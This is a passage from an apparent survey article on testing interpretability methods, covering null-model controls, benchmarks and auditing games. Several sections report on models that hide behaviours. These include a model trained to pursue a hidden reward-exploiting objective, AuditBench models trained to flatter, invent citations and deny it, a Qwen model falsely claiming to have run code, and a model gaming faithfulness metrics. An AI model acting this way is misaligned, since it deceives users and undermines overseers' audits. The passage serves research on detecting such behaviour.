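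Deletion tests avoid this problem by involving the model. They remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how far the network's score falls. But the score may fall only because the network has never seen an image with so many pixels missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect by removing 90 percent of the pixels at random from ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of a trained network dropped from about 77 percent to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on the damaged images reached 63.5 percent, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar images rather than lost information.

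They therefore proposed retraining after every deletion, a procedure they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each saliency method, they replaced between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels with an average colour, starting with the highest-ranked. They then trained five new networks on the altered images and measured how much accuracy had fallen. Their baselines were a random ranking of the pixels and an edge detector, neither of which depends on the network.

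Gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking on three datasets and at every level of deletion. They were no better than the edge detector. All three had seemed to work in the ordinary deletion test, which doesn't retrain the model. Plain SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants that square the noisy gradients or measure their variance did far better than random. The plain gradient had passed the randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues, so a method can depend on the model and still fail to find the pixels that matter.

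ROAR is also flawed, because it tests newly trained networks rather than the one the maps were supposed to explain. If a method removes a bird-shaped region, a new network may learn to recognize the bird from the shape of the hole, which can't happen when pixels are removed at random. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that the scores partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of how good the model or explanation method is. "Worse than random" is therefore too harsh a verdict on the maps. But the holes can't fully explain the maps' poor scores, because the two successful variants seemed to remove whole objects and accuracy still fell sharply.

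Deletion tests without retraining can also contradict one another. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, compared four saliency methods and an edge detector on a network that classifies small photographs. One of their measures was

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ [f(x) − f(xₖ)]

Here f is the network's score for its predicted label, xₖ is the image after k deletions, and the sum runs from k = 0 to L. A good map should give a high value if the program deletes the most relevant pixels first and a low value if it deletes the least relevant pixels first.

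The two versions of the test ranked the saliency methods in nearly opposite orders. The edge detector ranked first when the least relevant pixels were removed first, because it gives flat areas of colour a low rank, and removing them takes little information away from the network. Replacing pixels with random colours instead of the average colour also changed some rankings. Tomsett and colleagues then measured how consistently each test ranked the methods from one image to the next, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The highest value was 0.48, well below the 0.65 that they cite as a common minimum. The study covers only one network and one task, but it shows how a developer could honestly report a favourable score when another reasonable test would give an unfavourable one.

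A benchmark can be manipulated without changing the explanations it evaluates. For text classifiers, a widely used pair of scores measures whether the prediction changes when the words highlighted by the explanation are removed, and whether it stays the same when only those words remain. In 2023, Jennifer Hsia and colleagues showed how to raise both scores without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary texts. Texts with missing words look different from ordinary ones, so a model can learn to treat them differently. It can raise both scores by keeping its prediction when given only the highlighted words and changing it when given only the rest.

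SAE researchers face a milder version of this problem. They use scores such as those in SAEBench to decide which designs are better, but two of these scores didn't change when Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions. A developer who relied on those two scores could improve the encoder without noticing that the directions had become useless. Similarly, the SAE with the most latents for single words may get the highest auto-interpretability score. Heap and colleagues now describe such metrics as useful but insufficient proxies.

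Benchmarks for auditing language models can also credit a tool with information that an auditor could have found without it. *Pando* (2026) points out that if prompting alone reveals what a model is hiding, an auditor's success is little evidence that the interpretability tool helped. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in the fact-retrieval questions for verbalizers, because a model could answer them from the text.

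### The argument from incentives

Saliency research offers some support for the idea that attractive pictures helped a method more than hard tests did. Adebayo and colleagues write that visual appeal often guided new methods, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* traces how each new variant made the maps look cleaner. It quotes the SmoothGrad paper, whose authors noted the lack of ground truth and chose to "follow prior work and focus on two aspects of qualitative evaluation". Nauta and colleagues summarize an argument by Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos that researchers too often assume a method is faithful, and that interpretability papers should state falsifiable hypotheses.

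In their 2018 essay *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticized machine learning papers more broadly for presenting speculation as explanation and for failing to identify which part of a method produced an improvement. They suggested, explicitly as speculation, that the causes might include the field's rapid growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers, and a readiness to excuse weak arguments when the results are strong.

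Weak methods can spread even if everyone is honest. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath showed this in a 2016 computer model, *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*. Each simulated laboratory has a power W, which is its chance of detecting a true effect, and puts a certain effort e into avoiding mistakes. Its false-positive rate is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

When statistical power (W) is 0.8, lowering a laboratory's effort from 75 to 1 raises its false-positive rate from 5 to 67 percent. If one in ten tested hypotheses is true, the share of positive results that are false rises from 36 to 88 percent. Laboratories that put in more effort complete fewer studies, and positive results are easier to publish. New laboratories copy those with the most publications, so effort declines over generations without anyone intending it. In the simulations, replication slowed this decline but did not stop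 it.

Comparing results with those from a random network resembles effort in this model, because it takes time and can turn a positive result into a negative one. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tests 141 hypotheses about geometric patterns in models of biological data. About 40 looked at least somewhat positive, roughly 27 of those survived a first comparison with a null model, and fewer than 15 survived a stricter one. Reporting only the 40 promising results would have been very misleading. Barez and colleagues also warn that evaluations of interpretability methods may leave out negative results and failures.

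Computing time is probably not the main deterrent to running these checks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several kinds of null model need at most one extra run of the network, and that 20 random copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05. SAEs take longer to check, since each random network needs its own SAE. Checking a probe, however, takes little computing time, and the researcher's greater risk is losing a publishable result. Whether this risk deters researchers is conjecture.

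The volume of papers may add to the pressure. The number of explanation papers rose steadily from 2016 to 2020 in the sample Nauta and colleagues reviewed. Reviewers with more papers to read plausibly ask for fewer controls, but none of the surveys above tested this.

### Evidence against a purely incentive-based account

Critical papers have been rewarded too, so a researcher looking for recognition could reasonably choose to write one. The tests by Adebayo and colleagues and by Hooker and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS, one of the field's most prestigious conferences, and became standard references. The recent critiques of SAEs by Heap and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues also appeared at leading conferences. Nauta and colleagues found that papers applying or evaluating existing methods, instead of introducing new ones, became much more common in 2019 and 2020.

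Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues examined, 11 cited an earlier paper that had criticized the lack of testing with people. However, only six of those 11 ran such a test themselves, about the same proportion as in the whole group. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that citing a warning doesn't guarantee a change in practice.

A more serious objection is that explanation methods would be hard to correct under any incentives. Hooker and colleagues point out that researchers wouldn't need to estimate which inputs matter if they already knew. Moshkovitz and colleagues contrast explanation research with deep learning, where researchers also tried many methods before they had a theory, but could discard bad ideas because better methods made measurably better predictions. Explanation research has no comparably clear signal of progress. Even a careful researcher with no career worries could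 have trusted guided backpropagation in 2016, because nobody had yet shown that it approximately recovers the input image.

The early controls help separate these two accounts. Before 2018, researchers may simply not have thought of replacing a trained image network with a random one. By 2023 the idea was well known, and Bricken and colleagues had applied it to SAEs. A lack of ground truth doesn't explain why the comparison remained unusual for SAEs until 2025. Incentives might explain it, but so might their apparently reassuring result, or the common habit of copying the previous paper's evaluation. We can't tell which from the surveys, because they cover only what researchers did.

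Critiques also need correcting. Heap and colleagues first released their paper in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, a title that encourages readers to draw a conclusion about SAEs. The conference version's title makes a claim only about the scores, which fits the evidence better.

### What other sciences changed

Psychology went through a similar crisis in the 2010s, when many published results failed to replicate. *The Dead Salmons* lists the main reforms. Researchers began to preregister studies by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, use larger samples, and correct for multiple comparisons. Some journals introduced registered reports, which they accept or reject based on the plan, before anyone knows the results. This changes researchers' incentives because a negative result no longer prevents publication.

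Some evidence suggests that registered reports work. In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared them with ordinary psychology papers and found that the first hypothesis tested was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports. Part of this difference may come from the choice of topics, since many registered reports were attempts to replicate earlier findings that the researchers may have doubted. But it is hard to believe that the hypotheses in ordinary papers were right 96 percent of the time.

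It is less clear whether the reforms as a whole have made new findings more reliable. A 2023 paper by John Protzko and colleagues reported that discoveries made with preregistration, large samples and open methods replicated very well. The journal retracted it in 2024, partly because the authors had wrongly stated that they preregistered the analyses behind their main claim. The retraction removed one of the most direct pieces of evidence that these practices work, though it doesn't show that they are ineffective.

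Brain imaging researchers became more careful about multiple comparisons in the years around the dead salmon study, but other errors remained. As *The Dead Salmons* recounts, a 2016 study found that widely used statistical procedures still produced too many false positives. In 2020, research groups that analysed the same brain scans to answer the same questions reached different results.

Interpretability researchers can rerun an experiment on the same network as often as they like and create a null model whenever they need one. This is an advantage, but it also makes preregistration harder to enforce, because someone with access to a model can run the whole analysis before registering it. Psychologists can't do this as easily because they have to recruit participants first.

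## Design rules that would prevent the failure

Researchers can use this access to the network for routine checks on every explanation method. No single check would have exposed all seven cases.

### Reporting the difference from a null model

The most direct rule is to run a method on both the trained network and several null models, and to report the difference instead of the raw score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a significance test. The researcher chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network and for B null models, fitting a new explainer each time. If b of the null models score at least as high as the trained network, then

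p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

The 1s count the trained network itself. If it were no different from the null models, it would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1).

Suppose a probe for tense is 89 percent accurate on a trained network. On 20 copies with random weights it averages 87 percent, and two of the copies reach 89 percent or more. Then b = 2 and p = (2 + 1)/(20 + 1) ≈ 0.14, which is little evidence that training mattered. Suppose a probe for the depth of the grammatical tree is only 60 percent accurate on the trained network, but averages 45 percent on the random copies and never exceeds 49. Then b = 0 and p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048, the smallest value possible with B = 20, so this probe is better evidence that the network learned something, despite its lower accuracy.

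The researcher should report the difference (2 points and 15 points here) along with the p-value, because an advantage of a tenth of a point could also give p = 0.048 if the random copies hardly vary. Testing many layers requires more null models. If the usual threshold of 0.05 is divided equally among 12 layers, each p-value must be at most 0.05/12 (about 0.0042), which takes at least 239 null models.

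Using many null models is practical for probes but not for SAEs. Each SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* took about 12 hours to train on one A100 chip, so even 20 null models would take 240 hours for one layer. The paper's baselines, which freeze parts of the SAE at random values, require only a few extra SAEs, but they test what the SAE learned rather than what the network learned.

A comparison with random networks would have exposed the failures of guided backpropagation, the tense probes, the auto-interpretability score and the non-linear alignment maps. It would have missed the problem with attention, because attention weights change with the model. It might also have given false reassurance about verbalizers. A verbalizer trained on Llama3 probably couldn't decode a randomized Llama3, so its accuracy would collapse. That drop would look like evidence that the verbalizer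 normally reports information in the target model.

### Choosing the null model

*The Dead Salmons* lists several alternatives to random weights and asks researchers to report which option they chose, because each tests something different.

| Null model | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input | Did training contribute to the result? |
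| Layers random, trained embeddings kept | Also what the network learned about single tokens | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One block of layers random | What the network learned elsewhere | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | Is the result specific to individual units? |
| Labels shuffled | The trained network and its activations | Could the explainer get this score by chance or by memorizing? |
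| Early checkpoint | Architecture and the start of training | Did later training produce the result? |

The wrong null model can make a test meaningless. A linear probe computes w · h from an activation h. If a rotation R turns every activation into Rh, the probe can use the weights Rw and get the same result, because (Rw) · (Rh) = w · h. Its accuracy would be about the same on every rotated copy, and p would be close to 1 however much the network had learned. Rotation is a good test of a different claim, such as that unit 7 records tense, because unit 7 holds a different mixture of information after each rotation.

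Shuffled labels are a weak null model for claims about training. A probe on a random network can also do much better on real labels than on shuffled ones, because real labels depend on the words in the text. Randomizing a single block can make a faithful explanation look insensitive to the model, because the rest of the network stays trained and the explanation may hardly change, as Binder and colleagues pointed out for saliency maps.

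### Trying the task from the input alone

An input-only baseline attempts the same task as the explainer without the network's internals, and should otherwise match it as closely as possible. Earlier examples were the text-only language model for verbalizers, the edge detector for saliency maps, and the correlation in activity between genes for attention.

These baselines roughly matched the verbalizers on fact retrieval, the saliency maps in the retraining test of Hooker and colleagues, and Geneformer's attention weights in one cell type. The rule doesn't help with causal alignments, because swapping internal states requires a network. It also wouldn't have revealed that many sets of attention weights give the same prediction.

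A tie with the baseline doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. A good reader can tell the sentiment of a film review from its text, whether or not the network represents sentiment. The result also depends on which model reads the text, as Bazzani and Mossing found when they compared a weaker and a stronger one. Facts that no reader could get from the input, such as the secret words in the Taboo models, are therefore better for testing explanation methods.

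### Showing results across capacities

Nobody knows in advance how powerful an explainer should be, so researchers can repeat the analysis with explainers of increasing capacity, on both the trained network and a null model, and publish all the results. If a simple explainer works only on the trained network, its success probably depends mostly on what the network learned. If only a powerful explainer works, and it also works on the null model, its success probably comes from its own capacity.

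Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, found a similar pattern with a different kind of test. They trained language models on blatant examples of an unwanted behaviour while updating only a random share of the adjustable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer updated weights to learn to show it openly. Earlier researchers had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When 5 percent of the adjustable weights were updated, the model reached 64 percent of its full-training score for claiming to have run code, and 0 percent for the other two behaviours. It learned nothing when too few weights were updated and every behaviour when all of them were, so neither extreme revealed a difference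 between the behaviours.

Leaderboards can push researchers towards more powerful explainers. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that uses IIA to score methods for locating an algorithm's variables in a language model. In a competition based on it, one team added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation. Average IIA on Llama-3.1 rose from 58 to 70 percent for the country a city is in, and from 75 to 83 or 84 percent for its continent. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) warns that such methods might find features that aren't in the model, and calls for more controls. One such control would be to run the methods on a randomized Llama.

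This rule would have exposed the non-linear alignment maps and the MLP probes that memorized random labels. It doesn't apply to guided backpropagation because it has no trained explainer to limit.

### Why formal axioms were not enough

Another approach is to accept only methods that satisfy certain axioms. Two popular ones are completeness and linearity. Completeness, mentioned earlier, requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. Linearity requires that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution is the same as if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients satisfies both axioms, as does SHAP, a widely used method that divides credit for a prediction among the features.

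*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that satisfying the two axioms doesn't guarantee a useful answer. If the model can be moderately complex, as neural networks are, any method that satisfies both axioms can do no better than random guessing at how the output would respond if one feature of x changed.

Two models with a single input show how this can happen:

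f(x) = x

g(x) = min(3x, 2 − x)

The models f and g both give 0 at the baseline x̄ = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so completeness forces the attribution at x = 1 to be 1 for both. But increasing x slightly from there raises the output of f and lowers the output of g. If the output were a credit score, an applicant could learn whether to raise or lower x from the gradient (1 for f, −1 for g), but not from the attribution.

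The gradient was less helpful in the earlier saturation example, which concerned the difference from the baseline, but an applicant wants to know the effect of a small change. The axioms make an attribution add up correctly, but they don't ensure that it measures what the user wants to know.

The theorem is about the worst case, so these methods could still work well on many models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. People do draw the inferences that the theorem rules out. In a study of clinical trials that Bilodeau and colleagues cite, researchers took near-zero Shapley values (the numbers SHAP computes) to mean that a rule about who could join a trial had no effect on patients' survival.

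Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to test it. For example, to check whether a network relies on a watermark in X-ray images, one can alter the watermark in many ways and see whether the output changes.

### Declaring the task in advance

*The Dead Salmons* extends this advice to all explanation methods. It recommends that researchers specify the questions an explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure error. For a claim about how a language model picks the right name in a sentence, the questions could be what the model answers after various swaps. The allowed explanations could be all sets of up to ten attention heads, and the error could be the share of the model's answers that an explanation predicts wrongly. Once the researcher has chosen the task, which explanation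 has the lowest error is a factual matter.

Writing this down takes little effort, and the paper doesn't require formal notation. Running enough experiments takes more. Suppose a network has 20 parts that can each be 0 or 1. Forcing one part at a time to each value takes 40 experiments. Testing every combination, with each part forced to 0, forced to 1 or left alone, takes 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, so researchers can run only a small selection.

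A declaration also doesn't stop researchers from choosing a task that favours their preferred explanation. They can make an explanation look unique by allowing only a few candidates, but readers can at least see how few they allowed.

A declared task for guided backpropagation might have been to predict which pixels, if altered, would change the network's label. Its maps would probably have done badly, because they hardly differ between labels.

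### Predicting the effects of new interventions

An explanation should predict the effects of changes to the input or the network that weren't used to find the explanation. The researcher writes down the prediction, makes the change and counts how often the prediction is right. This test would have exposed probes for properties that a network records but doesn't use. It would also have exposed the alignment maps on random language models if it used unfamiliar names.

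*MIB* builds part of this rule into a benchmark. It fixes the swaps in advance and keeps a private test set with new names and objects for the indirect object task. However, the team that added non-linear functions did not submit results for that task.

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues applied the idea to features of language models. If a feature represents coffee, making it more active should make the model write about coffee. They tested ten such topics with 210 open-ended prompts on four models, and also measured whether the text stayed coherent. The logit lens, which reads activations using the model's own output weights, generally worked better than SAEs and probes. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that many SAE latents had the wrong labels and that the probes had learned spurious correlations. Interventions on features often made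 the text less coherent, and asking the model to mention the topic worked better.

A successful intervention can still mislead if it puts the network into a state that never occurs normally, as in the small network that Makelov, Lange and Nanda constructed. The rule is also hard to apply to saliency maps, because the results of deletion tests depend on how one deletes the pixels.

### Reporting every explanation that fits

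When several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them. In the small system where A and B both copy the input, if the only evidence is the normal output, they should report that either part is sufficient.

Researchers could repeat the search from different random starts, keep every explanation whose error is close to the lowest, and report what these explanations have in common. They could also assign each candidate explanation a probability and update it after each experiment. Either approach would have shown that many sets of attention weights give the same prediction, and that non-linear maps can match two algorithms to one network, but they would not have revealed the failure of guided backpropagation, which produces only one saliency map. A large network may also have too many explanations for researchers to list or readers to understand.

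Retraining a model can also change how its features rank by importance. For example, a credit model may rely mainly on income after one training run and on the ratio of debt to income after another. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that if some features are strongly correlated, no ranking can reflect the model faithfully, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order at once. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They recommend averaging the attributions over at least 25 trained models and reporting a tie when two features can't be separated.

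A tie describes the data well, but it may be wrong for the one model that a bank uses. If that model relies mainly on income, a faithful explanation should rank income first. If retraining changes the model, the ranking should change too.

### Testing on planted mechanisms

Researchers can check an explanation method directly if they know what it should find. They build or train a network with a known mechanism, apply the method, and compare the result with that mechanism. They also apply the method to a similar network without the mechanism to measure how often it falsely reports one.

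Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested five methods on 24 abnormal image classifiers and compared them with 12 normal ones that differed only in their random seeds. For each method E and image x, they computed

A = (average distance from the abnormal network's picture to the normal networks' pictures) / (average distance between the normal networks' pictures)

A method detected an abnormal network if the network's average score over 50 images was higher than that of every normal network. Ten of the abnormal networks had obvious abnormalities, such as training on very noisy images, which usually lowered their accuracy. The rest had subtler ones. Six had a backdoor, meaning that a certain pattern of pixels made them give wrong labels. Four were trained on images with the label's number printed in a corner, three were trained without one of the classes, and one was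 trained on photographs with blurred faces. The table shows how many networks each method detected.

| Method | Obvious (10) | Backdoor (6) | Printed label (4) | Missing class or blurred faces (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| GradCAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Guided GradCAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

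Caricatures are artificial images that show what a layer responds to in a photograph. They detected the most networks overall but missed half of the subtle abnormalities. Beating all 12 normal networks corresponds to a p-value of about 1/13 (0.077), so a few of the detections could be due to chance.

Guided backpropagation failed the randomization test, but in a second experiment it distinguished almost perfectly between images that contained a backdoor's pattern and images that didn't. An edge detector couldn't have done this, because it would produce the same picture for every network. This is good evidence that training affects the maps, although they missed many of the faults an engineer would want to find.

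Abnormal training only reveals that something is different. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) planted complete algorithms in 86 small transformers. They specified which part of a network should perform each step, then trained the network so that swapping the state of a part had the same effect as swapping the corresponding variable in the algorithm. Other parts of the network could still influence the answer, so they added a penalty whenever swapping the state of one of those parts changed the output.

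*MIB* includes a network of this kind that performs the indirect object task. Methods for finding circuits rank the network's connections by importance, and their score is the probability that a connection in the planted circuit ranks above one outside it. Arad and colleagues report that a random ranking scored 0.44 and the best method 0.81. The methods therefore find much of the circuit, but even the best one ranks about a fifth of these pairs in the wrong order.

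Natural networks are probably harder to explain, because they are trained without the extra penalty that removes backup mechanisms, a major source of non-unique explanations. Gupta and colleagues also note that each of their networks performs only one task, so it has too few features to test SAEs properly. Artificial data with known features, as in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, partly address this problem.

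### Auditing games

In an auditing game, people or AI agents look for a behaviour that someone else has trained into a model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers. Three of four teams found the objective. Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because the players know the answer afterwards.

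Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used an AI agent instead. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, and not to admit it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the right behaviour.

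The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of its attempts with only ordinary conversation and in 58.0 percent with its best tool, which didn't use the model's internals. In that tool, an auxiliary AI model wrote many text openings, and the target continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that read or changed activations never did as well, and SAEs gave little benefit overall. On the models easiest to audit, the activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but on models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it slightly.

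Comparing a tool with ordinary conversation isn't enough, as one case shows. On a model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, SAEs raised the agent's success from 1 to 8 of 16 attempts, but two tools that didn't use the model's internals reached 15 of 16. The SAE provided real evidence, but the agent could have found it more easily elsewhere.

The tools may provide relevant information despite their low scores. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes ignored a useful tool or failed to turn good evidence into the right guess. The hidden behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because narrow training tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations.

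For the test to be fair, the model must also show the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that all their Llama models showed the intended behaviour more often than the original model. But when Kane and colleagues screened 13 of the smaller Qwen versions, only seven clearly showed the intended behaviour, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may be right.

### Practical use, simpler models and exploration

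Some researchers prefer to judge explanation methods by whether they help solve a practical problem, which avoids having to define a single correct explanation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted this approach in 2025 and called it pragmatic interpretability. The team chooses concrete problems in AI safety, measures progress on test tasks and tries simple methods first, rather than trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

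But tests of usefulness need the same controls. *The Dead Salmons* points out that a practical benchmark without a null model can reward a method that found nothing. *AuditBench* and the experiments of Bhalla and colleagues used simple prompting methods as a baseline for judging more complicated ones. An explanation that is useful on one task may also not be useful on another, especially if it helps for reasons unrelated to how the model works.

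Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should avoid the problem in high-stakes decisions by using models simple enough to understand. One of her examples is a short list of rules that uses a defendant's age, sex and number of earlier offences to predict whether they will be arrested again, about as accurately as a secret commercial system. The rules are the model, so there is no separate explanation that could be insensitive to it. Her argument is strong for tabular data with a few meaningful columns. But nobody has a comparably simple replacement for a large language model, and the dispute over attention weights showed that building part of an explanation into a network isn't enough.

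*The Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work from its rules, because that work is meant to find hypotheses, not test them. Requiring 20 null models before anyone may look at a latent would slow research for little benefit. Bricken and colleagues learned a lot just by reading the latents of a random network. But if a researcher goes on to claim that the trained network uses a particular latent, they need to test that claim on new data.
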